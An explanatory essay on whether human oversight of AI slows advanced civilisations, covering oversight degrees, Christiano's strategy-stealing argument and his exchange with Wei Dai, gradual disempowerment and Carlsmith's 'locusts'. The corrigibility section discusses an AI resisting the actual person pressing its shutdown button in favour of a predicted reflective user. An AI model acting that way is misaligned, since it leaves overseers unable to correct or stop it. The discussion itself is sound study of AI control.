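# Whether human oversight imposes a persistent efficiency penalty on advanced civilisations

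## What human oversight is, and the ways it could slow a civilisation down

Human oversight of machines is any arrangement in which human decisions can still direct, correct or stop what the machines do. It can be as close as requiring a technician to press a button before a robot arm moves, or as loose as a population setting its machines' ultimate goals and leaving the rest to them. Most of the people who now study it are engineers, lawyers and psychologists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar across those fields, treats oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger system for managing risk. The term covers both time-critical work, such as supervising autonomous vehicles, and slow decisions in medicine and the courts.

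The same idea raises the question of how much human oversight would slow down a whole civilisation. Suppose two civilisations have the same technology, the same resources and machines more capable than any person, but the machines answer to humans in one and to nobody in the other. The first civilisation might lose a few years and then keep pace for good, or it might fall a little further behind every century until the other holds nearly everything worth having. In the second case, people who want to stay in charge will face steady pressure to give up control.

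### Four degrees of oversight

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles from a distance. More recently Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, graded AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These scales fit one person with one task. For a whole civilisation it matters more how high the human decisions sit, between single acts at the bottom and ultimate purposes at the top. Four degrees are enough to work with:

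1. Humans approve each act. Nothing happens until a person has agreed to it.
2. Humans approve plans. The machines propose a course of action, a person accepts or amends it, and the machines carry it out without asking again at every step.
3. Humans set goals and keep the power to revise them. The machines choose the plans as well as the acts, but people can change the goals later or shut the machines down.
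4. Humans set goals once and step back. No later human decision has any effect.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows the difference between approving acts and approving plans. A user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent drafts a plan with a literature review, some research questions and a search for data. The user prefers to hold off on the data, so the agent drops that step and carries out the rest. If the user had insisted on approving every search and every page the agent opened, the same agent would have been working under act-by-act approval. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable machine can be required to ask before it does anything. The arrival of superhuman machines therefore does not by itself fix the degree of oversight, which people either choose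 or are forced into by competition.

Human approval of every action becomes impossible once AI agents run long and complex chains of actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The document recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Approval that people give as a matter of routine provides no oversight, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out. The same study distinguishes real-time supervision from "anticipatory" oversight, in which people shape the range of permitted actions before a system runs or between its cycles. Setting goals for a civilisation's machines is a large-scale form of anticipatory oversight.

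Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is a present-day proposal that comes close to an arrangement in which people can still revise the goals. It looks at handing AIs the job of dealing with the risks from powerful AI, while humans keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers a case in which the goals are fixed once, and artificial general intelligence does most of the useful work, makes the most important decisions and enforces the law. Assadi would still count this as humanity choosing its future, provided that some group of humans at one point decided what the AI's goals were and those goals never drift.

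The phrase "humans set only the final goals" covers both goals that humans can later revise and goals that are fixed permanently, and arguments about efficiency often shift between the two. (A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else.) Revisable goals require corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction, redirection or shutdown from its overseers, and a working line of communication to wherever the machines have gone. Fixed goals require neither, so they slow a civilisation down less, but nobody can repair a mistake in them. It is debatable whether an arrangement that no one can alter still counts as oversight, but it belongs on the scale because a human decision continues to direct everything that happens afterwards.

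### Three sources of cost

Decision latency is the time a process waits for a human decision. Suppose machines can design a factory in an hour and a planning committee takes a month to approve it. Nearly all of the elapsed time is waiting, and machines ten times as fast would save less than an hour. Latency therefore matters more as machines speed up, unless they need human decisions less often or can do something useful while they wait. Under revisable goals, they may not have to wait at all, because they act on their current goals until new ones arrive.

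A value constraint rules out an action or strategy because it conflicts with what the humans care about. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies that give their AI agents the rule "don't break the law" and less scrupulous companies that tell theirs not to get caught. He argues that the second kind of agent will generally do better because it has more options. It may rarely break the law, but it can when that gives it an advantage. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since an agent doesn't have to use an extra option. But it leaves open the size of the advantage, which depends on how often the forbidden action beats the best permitted one and on how everyone else treats cheats.

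Oversight overhead is the labour, computation and equipment spent on supervising work instead of doing it. If a shipyard runs a hundred computers and five of them only check the others, the computing overhead is five per cent. The wages of the people who read the checkers' reports are additional overhead.

Moving up the scale of degrees reduces latency and overhead, because there are fewer decisions to wait for and fewer to supervise, but it does much less to reduce value constraints. People who set goals once and then stop supervising can still include a ban on slavery, and machines that followed those goals would forgo profitable slavery without any human telling them to. A civilisation with no committees or inspectors might therefore still be at a disadvantage purely because of its values.

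These losses of efficiency should be weighed against the waste and damage that oversight prevents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that an agent can avoid spending a great deal of effort on the wrong thing by asking a person early on what a request means. The civilisation without oversight has no such check, and if its machines occasionally wreck something large, the comparison should include that loss. But more supervision does not always give more protection. The same paper warns that too much of it reduces the gains from delegation, and that reviewers do worse work when requests come too often or with too little time. A civilisation that insisted on approving every act could therefore lose the most efficiency and still have some of the poorest oversight.

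### Costs paid once and costs that compound

A one-off loss lowers a civilisation's size by a fixed factor or delays its growth by a fixed time. Suppose both civilisations double in size every ten years, but the one with human oversight first spends ten years arguing about its goals. The delay leaves it half the size of the other, which is a large loss, but the ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling.

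A compounding penalty lowers the rate of growth, so the gap widens for as long as growth lasts. Suppose the unsupervised civilisation grows by 2 per cent a year and the supervised one by 1.9 per cent. After a century the supervised one is about 9 per cent smaller, which hardly anyone would notice. After a thousand years it is less than two fifths of the other's size, and after five thousand years less than one per cent. From about the seven-hundredth year on, the difference in growth sets it back more than the ten years of argument do. It is uncertain whether anything can grow for that long, and if growth stops early, the gap stops widening before it becomes decisive.

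The same form of oversight can make a civilisation poorer without slowing its growth, or it can slow the growth itself. If a civilisation gives up some consumption to provide checking like that done by the shipyard's five computers, it is somewhat poorer at every moment but grows as fast as before. If it uses machines that would otherwise have built more machines, it grows more slowly and falls further and further behind a civilisation without oversight. Similarly, a month's wait for the committee before a single great project delays that project by a month. But if each new generation of machines must wait a month before starting on the next, the delay recurs indefinitely, and if a generation takes only a month to build, the wait halves the pace. Much of the disagreement about oversight is over whether humans are part of the process by which the civilisation reproduces its own productive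 capacity.

### Rivals at home and rivals elsewhere

A slower civilisation with no rival gets to the same place later. It may still lose something through the delay, but not to anyone else. It can lose ground only if it has a rival, and how much that matters depends greatly on who the rival is.

A rival at home is a faction from the same planet. It starts at about the same time with about the same technology, so small differences can decide the outcome. It also trades, recruits and perhaps fights from the first day. Even a one-off delay of ten years can be fatal if it means losing a war. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone ended up farming, though most people would probably not have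 chosen it.

Assadi calls a result like this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have picked. Three things could in principle prevent it. A world government might ban the advantageous practice, many powers might agree to refrain from it, or defence might be so much easier than attack that each community could ignore competitive pressure. All three are at least conceivable among neighbours. A law that places the same oversight burden on every faction gives none an edge over the others.

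No such law binds a civilisation that arose around another star or in another galaxy. Assadi mentions in a footnote, crediting Lukas Finnveden, that the challenge returns every time civilisations from different planets meet, but doesn't pursue the point. Of the three remedies, a strong defence is the only one a planet could prepare alone. A settlement that solves the problem at home might even make it worse abroad, if it produces a careful, unified civilisation that then meets one that never slowed down.

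However, planets have been forming for billions of years, so rival civilisations that arose independently would probably reach the same technology many thousands or millions of years apart. If one had a million-year head start, a ten-year debate about goals would be irrelevant, and a ten-thousand-year delay nearly so. A lasting disadvantage, such as slower growth or slower travel, could still matter despite such a gap, as could a weakness that appears only when the two meet.

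### What a figure from today's models could tell

The nearest thing to a measure of oversight's efficiency penalty is the alignment tax, which is the extra expense or lost performance of an AI system that does what people want, compared with one built without that requirement. The two are related but different. A well-aligned system may need less oversight, so spending on alignment during training could reduce overhead later.

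Such a figure might bear on the distant future if it reflects something general. Checking work always takes effort, and a rule against lying removes options from any agent that obeys it. A series of measurements could also show whether the drop in performance grows or shrinks as models improve, which would be more useful than any single number. But a two per cent drop on a test does not imply a two per cent drop in a civilisation's growth rate, and no one knows how to convert one into the other. The figure also belongs to a particular training method, which engineers may replace within a year. And a civilisation that pays to train a system once can spread the expense over as many copies as it runs.

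It is hard to guess even whether the efficiency penalty from oversight will grow or shrink. If people relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, the penalty should shrink. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI labour to become far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. Insisting on close oversight would then reduce efficiency more with each generation of machines.

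### Two opposed answers

On one view, the efficiency penalty is lasting and decides the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede control, perhaps so much that they could no longer compete. In a scenario that Hendrycks labels speculative, oversight ends without anyone deciding to abolish it. People check the machines' work carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, they drop the checks to save effort.

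David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, goes further. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop but that competitive pressure will stop them from keeping that promise, even if every AI does exactly as its operator says. He compares humanity with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. If the comparison is apt, revisable goals are at risk too, because people could keep the formal right to change the machines' goals long after losing the means to enforce it. Duvenaud concedes that his argument is not conclusive and that humans might keep collecting a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

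The opposite view is that the efficiency penalty falls to almost nothing once humans set only the final goals. People then do none of the work and delay none of the decisions. Their machines can mine, build, bargain and fight just as a rival's machines do, and differ only in what the resources are eventually used for. The general form of this claim is the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans with aligned AI can copy any rival's strategy and gain similar flexible influence (resources and power whose use they can decide later). A company that fails because a manager had to sign every purchase order is not evidence against this view, which assumes that humans no longer approve such routine decisions.

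The two sides are partly talking about different degrees of oversight. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about companies applies most directly to approval of acts and plans, which the optimists are happy to abandon. The two sides still disagree about the goals themselves. The optimists' answer works only if machines hold on to human goals over enormous stretches of time, and if those goals put them at little disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals or against "locusts", hypothetical agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible.

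## Philosophical arguments for leaving humans only the final goals

The best-known argument that humans can stay in charge with almost no disadvantage comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a world in which unaligned AI (systems with goals that no human wanted them to have) controls 1 per cent of all resources, while humans with aligned AI control the other 99 per cent. He argues that the humans can expect to have about 99 per cent of the influence over the distant future, provided that the strategy-stealing assumption holds. If he is right, a civilisation run by humans can keep its share against rivals that have removed humans from control.

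### The strategy-stealing argument

Suppose humans have 99 times the resources of an unaligned AI, divided into 99 equal parts. If each part, with its own people and aligned machines, can gather influence as effectively as the AI, there are a hundred competitors of equal size and ability. By symmetry, each should expect a hundredth of the total influence, so the human parts together should expect 99 per cent. This argument depends almost entirely on the supposition of equal effectiveness, which is the strategy-stealing assumption itself.

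The word "stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In a game like noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because if a winning strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move, which does no harm, and then use that strategy herself. She wouldn't need to spy on her opponent to do so. Christiano similarly pictures an aligned AI using the same planning procedure that a rival would have used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. The computer engineer Wei Dai, his most persistent critic on this subject, suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name.

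Jessica Taylor proves the symmetry step in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*. In her game, players divide a fixed prize of one under rules that treat them all alike. She shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average if it knows how the others choose their actions. The coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposition, and each team independently draws its moves from the same probabilities that the opposition uses. Because the rules treat the teams and the opposition alike, they all expect the same share. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opposition can expect at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99 per cent.

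The theorem guarantees a coalition at most its proportional share, and sometimes less. One reader of Taylor's post found games in which a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can secure only half the prize. Minorities have no guarantee. In another of Taylor's examples, everyone names a number and the players who named the most popular one share the prize, so a majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. The symmetry argument therefore gives assurance to humans who start out ahead, but not to a civilisation that meets an older and larger neighbour.

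Taylor also points out that real strategies depend on circumstances. A plan for mining one asteroid is useless to someone who owns a different one, so the majority has to copy a method for turning one's own position into a plan. She does not say how anyone would extract that method from a rival's behaviour. Assuming a fixed prize is another idealisation. In a real contest someone can destroy part of the prize, or threaten to, which favours whoever minds the destruction least. The others are then handicapped more by their values than by oversight.

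### Why the influence has to be flexible

An unaligned AI whose goal is to fill the universe with one particular crystal already has a use for its resources, whereas people mostly don't know what they want in the long run. Their machines need to copy only the part of the AI's plan that gathers energy, computing power, money or allies, leaving out the part that makes crystals. They also need to hold these resources in a form that people can use once they have decided what they want.

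Dai objected that an unaligned AI is trying to achieve a specific goal, not to acquire influence, and that an aligned AI without such a goal cannot run the same procedure. Christiano replied that the assumption amounts to claiming that good plans for long-term impact can be turned into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. He said that even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for a wide variety of long-term goals.

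It seems plausible that an aligned AI running a trading firm could make the same trades as an unaligned one, with the profits going into a different account. It is less plausible that it could keep up in building specialised assets. An AI that only wants crystals can start early on factories that make nothing else, whereas the humans' machines must avoid commitments that their owners might regret. Humans are at a disadvantage here because they haven't yet decided what they want, though the difference should be small as long as both sides are mainly accumulating general resources.

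### Competing at machine speed, thinking at human speed

Christiano later described what the people would be doing in the meantime, in a discussion of decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation here means thinking about what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano worries that competition spoils deliberation because it pushes people to become good at winning fights and to adopt whatever beliefs spread most easily.

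One remedy is for Christiano's two characters, Alice and Bob, to agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. They would have to halt any fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, which Christiano thinks would be hard to achieve. Alternatively, each could delegate the competition to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Before long, Alice and Bob's own efforts would be so small compared with those of the AI systems that it would hardly matter whether they joined in. Each could think for as long as they like, then direct the AI to use its accumulated influence to pursue what they have decided they want.

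If Alice takes thirty years to decide what a good society would look like, her machines lose no time, because nothing they do in those years depends on her answer. In terms of the four degrees of oversight, Alice sets goals and keeps the power to revise them, and the only goal she must state at the start is to gather resources and keep her safe and in control.

Christiano expects people to use technology to be less hungry and less sick, but otherwise to change slowly, raising new generations and gradually refining their norms. He thinks humanity will eventually hand over responsibility to AI, but only after AI systems stop seeming alien.

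In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to a related idea, the "long reflection", in which society spends perhaps centuries working out its values before it does anything irreversible. Output that grows by 3 per cent a year is several hundred times larger after two centuries, so a society that wanted two centuries to prepare for changes on that scale would have to block growth. Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would take bans on AI development and space settlement. Decoupling avoids the objection because the machines keep the economy growing. The difficulty comes back in another form, since after two centuries Alice owns a fortune in an economy she took no part in building, and she depends on her machines to explain what she owns and what she could do with it.

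Slow deliberation becomes a disadvantage when something irreversible depends on its outcome, as the division of space might. In a discussion of his proposal, Christiano accepted that biological humans would probably still be deliberating when the first fast ships could leave. He had imagined them deliberating for ten or more years, perhaps up to a generation, and conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that people would reach their conclusions over years or decades, after quick agreements had spared them a large competitive loss for being slow. Decoupling therefore relies on a treaty at the point where human slowness would be the greatest disadvantage, and while Alice and Bob can sign one with each other, they cannot sign one with a civilisation that has never heard of them.

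### The costs of having people to look after

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Some concern the difficulty of aligning AI at all, and others concern the content of human values. Three arise because the civilisation still contains people who need protection, can change their minds and want to enjoy life.

People need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI needs none of these. A rival could release a pandemic or ruin the atmosphere without harming its own machines, and the humans' AI could not retaliate in the same way. The obvious defence is shelter, which might mean people living in sealed bunkers for as long as the danger lasted. If shelters for a fixed population take up 1 per cent of the economy today, they will take up 0.01 per cent once it is a hundred times larger. But the means of attack grow too, and protection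 has to keep up with them. The stakes also depend on the degree of oversight, because machines with fixed goals could carry on if the people were killed, whereas killing them would defeat the purpose of having machines hold resources in trust until people decide what to do with them.

A rival that cannot kill the overseers may still be able to persuade them. When an AI does what its user wants, an opponent can try to change what the user wants, using propaganda or arguments tailored to that person's weaknesses. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal has no owner to persuade, so it can use this tactic without being vulnerable to it. The humans' AI can screen what reaches them, but people who hear only what their machines let through are in a poor position to judge those machines. Even without a deceiver, people in a sufficiently strange conflict may have no settled intention for the AI to carry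 out. They then have to work out what they want during the fight, which decoupling was supposed to spare them.

People also use resources for things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose they control 99 per cent of the world's resources but invest only a tenth of that for the long run, because they want to live well now. The unaligned AI uses nothing for comfort and invests its entire 1 per cent. Humans then hold 9.9/10.9, or about 91 per cent, of the long-run investment. Their share has fallen by about eight percentage points, and the AI's has grown about ninefold.

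Christiano replies that this is a one-time advantage. He proposes counting only people's preferences about the long term. These preferences have fewer resources behind them at the start, but people acting on them can then copy any strategy the AI uses, so the ratio stays at 91 to 9.

He is right if people divide their wealth once and leave the invested part alone. But if they invest all of their 99 per cent and consume nine tenths of what it earns, then at a return of 2 per cent a year the AI's stock grows by 2 per cent and theirs by 0.2 per cent, and the AI catches up in about 260 years. Human enjoyment therefore reduces people's invested wealth only once if they pay for it from a separate fund, but slows its growth every year if they pay for it from investment income. Dai also noted that the one-time advantage may not stay one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time. For example,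 a generation that meant to leave the fund alone may have grandchildren who see no reason to.

Dai also thought the phrase "one-time" understated the loss. If people would wish on reflection that they had given more weight to the long term, even a single setback could deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano also worried that people would neglect the future, and particularly that some would give their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

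### Can a machine respect its user and still keep up?

The strategy-stealing argument requires machines that plan as well as a rival's and also accept correction from people. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Dai argued that these requirements conflict. Any human user makes many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist. For example, she may fail to see the value of a strategic location or of a technology that takes decades to develop. A corrigible AI respects her short-term preferences, including the mistaken ones. It will therefore do worse than an AI that understood her real goals and planned for them directly, and worse still if unaligned AIs are around to exploit her errors.

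He illustrated this with a game of chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was taking up better positions, but knowing that a better strategy existed wouldn't help him if he insisted on choosing his own moves. He could only respond by handing every move to an AI of his own that played directly to win.

Christiano answered that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not instructions like starting a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. An instruction to acquire flexible influence doesn't limit how cleverly the AI can plan.

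Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower agents, which did what the user would tell them to do or would most approve of. One of them learned that its user wanted an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and did not pursue very different short-term goals for the sake of her long-term values. It is easy to see why such an assistant would be safe and why an AI free to gather influence would be competitive. But Dai suspected that Christiano used the narrow meaning to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness, and that the vague term hid the switch.

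In a fuller reply, Christiano said that the narrow agents were steps in a training process and were never meant to exceed their overseer's abilities. The AI that people actually deployed would learn from a still more capable AI, which would know whatever unaligned systems knew about useful resources. He also said that corrigibility concerned short-term preferences "on reflection", meaning what the user would want for the near future if she had thought it through properly. He considered this the only sensible reading because a user in a very complex situation can't tell whether she is in control. Her wish to remain in control therefore has to refer to what she would count as control if she understood the situation. On reflection, she would also want the AI to collect resources whose usefulness she could not see for herself.

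Issa Rice, who was following the discussion, listed six things participants might mean by calling a preference short or long. They included how far into the future it extends, how much reflection it is based on, and whether a person can understand the AI's plan or only evaluate it with help. Christiano said he used "short" in only two of the six senses, for preferences about the near future and for judgements about the next action rather than open-ended pursuit of a distant goal. He later admitted that an earlier essay of his had used "narrow" for what he was now calling "short-term", so Dai's complaint about the wording was fair.

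The substantive disagreement was about a shutdown button. Dai thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers who introduced the technical notion of corrigibility wanted someone always to be able to stop the AI by pressing the button. He observed that an AI serving the preferences a user would have on reflection might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the user would prefer it to keep running, and would then resist the actual person trying to press the button. Christiano agreed that the AI would interpret notions like "shut down" and "remain in control" as the user would on reflection. He added that people might do better to enforce corrigibility in every case, as a safeguard, even where they would not want it on reflection.

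Christiano's broad reading answers Dai's worry about competitiveness by moving authority from the human overseer to a better-informed version of her, whose wishes the AI has to predict. If the prediction is good, she quickly gets what she would have wanted, but she has no independent way to find out if it is bad. Dai added that an AI could learn corrigibility easily and still learn the wrong way to extrapolate from a person's present opinions to the ones she would hold on reflection.

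A more recent technical proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), deals only with making an AI accept correction, or "corrigible". According to the paper, no earlier work had specified a corrigible goal that was competitive with non-corrigible ones. The paper gives a method for making a corrigible version of any goal that can have one, without loss of performance. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update to its goals without penalty, and that prediction determines its reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by blocking the update. An extension of the method makes any new agents the AI builds corrigible too.

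This removes one possible source of inefficiency, the effort an AI might put into resisting its overseers or avoiding correction. But it does not help Dai's chess player, because a machine that accepts every correction will also accept the bad ones and lose games as a result.

### Christiano's own doubts about decoupling

Christiano thinks that decoupling will be messy and cannot be complete. Persuasion is the hardest part, because it belongs to both activities he wants to separate. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to learn from each other and reach a compromise, but every conversation is also a chance to mislead. Each has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, either to manipulate or to avoid being manipulated, and this may push them to rely on AI systems they don't yet trust. An AI that faithfully follows their intentions does not solve the problem. They could deliberate separately,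 perhaps for a very long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and either might turn hostile in the meantime. They could agree on rules against manipulation, but they would first have to define it.

The balance of power also shifts while people think. Suppose Alice and Bob begin talks when neither knows who will end up stronger. Both would gladly promise to treat the other with respect. But they talk at a comfortable human pace while their machines compete at full speed, and before they have agreed on anything it is clear that Alice has won. She no longer has a selfish reason to make the promise. Neither side lost efficiency, since no machines had to wait for a decision, but by talking slowly they missed a bargain that was available only while neither knew who would win.

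Christiano's suggested remedies are admittedly strange. The two could quickly make a minimal agreement not to learn the result until they had settled on something better. Or they could agree to divide resources much later, according to a careful prediction of what they would have decided had they never learned who won. Both remedies require a fast decision at the start that the eventual winner then honours.

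Christiano's third doubt is that people would lose some of the competitive pressure to reason well. At present, a community that reasons badly tends to lose ground to others with more accurate views. If its machines protect its wealth whatever it believes, it can last indefinitely and eventually spend an enormous fortune on something absurd. A careless person, given enough time, may build a misaligned AI or go mad. Christiano finds it a little frightening that the only cure would be to wait for such people to come to their senses. He would like to keep some harmless competition, such as states trying to be pleasant places to live.

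Dai is more pessimistic about this problem. He suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest and the fear of it, and that without such pressure they drift as clothing fashions do. He estimated that people would lose well over half of all potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano put the loss at about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, which he thought competitive discipline might halve, and another 10 per cent from failures that are harder to avoid. Both estimates are guesses. Christiano also objected that there was little evidence for the permanent decline Dai feared. Goldstein and Salib favour competition more generally, arguing that markets and democratic argument force people to expose their ideas to others, whereas a moral visionary who retreats to the desert is safe from unwelcome truths but may die there without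 followers.

If competition does improve human judgement, a civilisation that adopted decoupling would keep up in resources but get worse at deciding what to do with them. This decline would not show up in any measure of efficiency.

### Efficient oversight, or very little of it

In Christiano's argument, the efficiency penalty is small because people no longer take part in any process that a rival could speed up. A small penalty doesn't show how much control they still have, just as a drop in a company's auditing costs may not show whether it found a quicker way to audit or dismissed its auditors.

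The argument gives no reason to expect a smaller efficiency penalty where humans approve each act. Christiano doesn't claim that a person could approve every move of a superhuman system without slowing it down, and Dai's chess example suggests that she could not. If she always agrees with the machine, she only adds delay, and if she overrules it, she usually makes the position worse. A civilisation that requires such approval becomes competitive by giving it up. Redwood Research expects the pressure to give it up to grow as AI becomes more capable, partly because early systems that only match top human experts might already run more than thirty times faster.

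Approval of plans is the one case in which oversight might become more efficient while remaining recognisably the same activity. Checking a plan can be much easier than inventing it, and AI assistants can help with the checking. Much depends on whether the overseer must understand a plan or only evaluate it, a distinction that Dai introduced and Rice included among the six senses. As Dai pointed out, an AI restricted to plans that its overseer can understand cannot steal a strategy too subtle for any human, so it is at a real disadvantage against a rival that can use one. If the overseer instead has other AI systems examine the plan and return a score, the penalty may be slight, but she is then trusting those systems, and most of her oversight consists of choosing them and arranging for them to check one another. Some of the saving at this degree of oversight is a gain in efficiency and some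 is a loss of control, and the share of each depends on how often a human without assistants could have caught a bad plan.

Christiano's argument is strongest where humans set goals and can revise them. The machines make nearly all the decisions, so humans oversee very little by number of decisions, but they still decide what everything else is for. Keeping that decision sacrifices little efficiency because gathering resources and using them are largely separable, and only the gathering is competitive. This is an efficient form of oversight, provided people can really revise the goals. For that, they have to survive, their opinions have to remain their own, and the machines have to obey the living person at least as readily as their model of her. Meeting each condition takes resources, and a rival can attack each of them.

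Reaching this position safely also takes extra research to keep successive generations of AI trustworthy and wise enough for people to rely on. Redwood Research calls this extra work, measured relative to the research needed to make the systems capable, the "deference-goodness tax". It might be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capability. The author expects it to become small eventually, and tentatively puts the chance that well-chosen initial systems would manage the risks with a lead of about a month over rivals at more than 90 per cent. If that is roughly right, the tax is a one-off delay, though one that matters greatly to a faction whose rival is two weeks behind.

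If humans set the goals once and then step back, oversight ends and no longer reduces efficiency. Nobody needs to keep assets flexible, and propagandists cannot change the goals because no human can. Choosing the goals still takes people time, but even that could be quick. Goldstein and Salib discuss a version of the long reflection in which a superintelligence does millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. They ask what happens if its conclusions are very different from anything people accept. Either society has to obey, in which case the last human decision was to switch the machine on, or the machine has to argue its case like anyone else and may convince nobody.

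Making the goals permanent would probably gain little, since revisable goals already leave the machines free to compete, and the potential loss is large. Christiano attributed most of his 10 per cent for avoidable failures to people's ability to lock in a poor view permanently. On that guess, permanent goals would be worth having only if keeping them open to revision put a tenth or more of the civilisation's prospects at risk, through persuasion, attacks on its people or mistaken corrections. The risk might be that large against a rival that specialised in persuasion.

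## Philosophical arguments that humane values are themselves a handicap

Even if machines pursued human goals perfectly and never waited for anyone's approval, value constraints would remain, and meeting those goals would still take resources. For example, a civilisation that wants its inhabitants to be happy has to devote some of its resources to their happiness.

In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He did not define "goodness" precisely, but his examples included consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Power wins competitions, and it is distinct from all of these, so each chance to trade some goodness for power may help whoever takes it. A long enough competition might gradually eliminate the goodness. Carlsmith compares this to a very intense job where the employer allows just enough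 holiday to keep people working, and consciousness might likewise be kept only as far as it is useful.

### Two kinds of alignment tax

Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. In most jobs today the three overlap, because people work largely for their own benefit. Once technology is mature, Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every job, and he doubts that a preference for human priests and poets will change this much. But human values could in principle remain competitive long after human workers do not, just as the parents can direct the guard without being good at fighting burglars themselves.

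He also splits the alignment tax into two parts. The first comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal. Clicks are easier to measure than goodness, so a machine that pursues clicks may be cheaper to build. The second comes from the content of the goal. If a publisher wants its machine to make readers wiser, training is expensive because nobody has a good measure of wisdom. Better methods might make training cheap, but the finished machine will still turn down a profitable hoax that a click-seeking machine would print. Better training cannot remove that loss, and might increase it by making the machine more scrupulous.

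Carlsmith thinks this second tax is the clearest way to understand why some people still worry about a world that has solved technical alignment, and he mentions *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, as an example. *Gradual Disempowerment* only partly fits this description, because the companies it describes as under human oversight also lose time and money to the oversight itself.

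### Races that agreement can stop, and rivals that want the race

Many pessimistic accounts of competition are about waste. Two states each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Similarly, several parties might race to settle space and burn enormous resources for speed, though all of them would prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races because everybody wants them to stop, and better technology may make promises easier to verify and harder to break. These races also don't put humane contestants at a particular disadvantage, since if all the contestants waste a third of their wealth, they are all poorer but their shares are unchanged.

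A failure of the strategy-stealing assumption puts good values at a disadvantage even when nobody is stuck in a wasteful race. Humans can copy the strategy of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants nothing but paperclips, because it too gathers resources to use later. Locusts, by contrast, want to burn resources and move on. Carlsmith imagines one arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. Anyone with a use for galaxies, including the paperclip maximiser, would think this a terrible trade-off and gladly sign a treaty against it. The locust would refuse to sign, and setting a good example wouldn't change its behaviour. If locusts can invade, the others must also keep up in weapons, which locusts are happy to go on building forever.

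The value of the locusts' 1 per cent advantage in speed depends on where the two sides start. If they leave at the same time and approach each other across an empty region, the locusts get 50.25 per cent of the distance between them and the other civilisation gets 49.75 per cent. If both set out from the same place in the same direction, the locusts reach every galaxy first and use up its resources before the other civilisation arrives.

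But somebody has to create the locusts, and it is hard to think who would want to. When an audience member suggested that some of these asymmetries might hurt bad agents as easily as good ones, Carlsmith conceded that his method was a bit of a cheat. He could search all possible value systems for one that would beat his own, and he had arrived at locusts by taking something everyone would agree not to do and imagining that somebody valued it for its own sake. Far fewer value systems actually compete. He also doubted that competitors can be ranked on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so even an agent designed purely for expansion might meet something that beats it.

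Carlsmith still thinks agents could become locusts gradually. Those who start to value growth or power for its own sake, and not only as a means to other ends, may gain a slight edge over neighbours who don't. Partial locusts could then appear long before full ones, without anyone designing them.

### How ordinary settlers might turn into locusts

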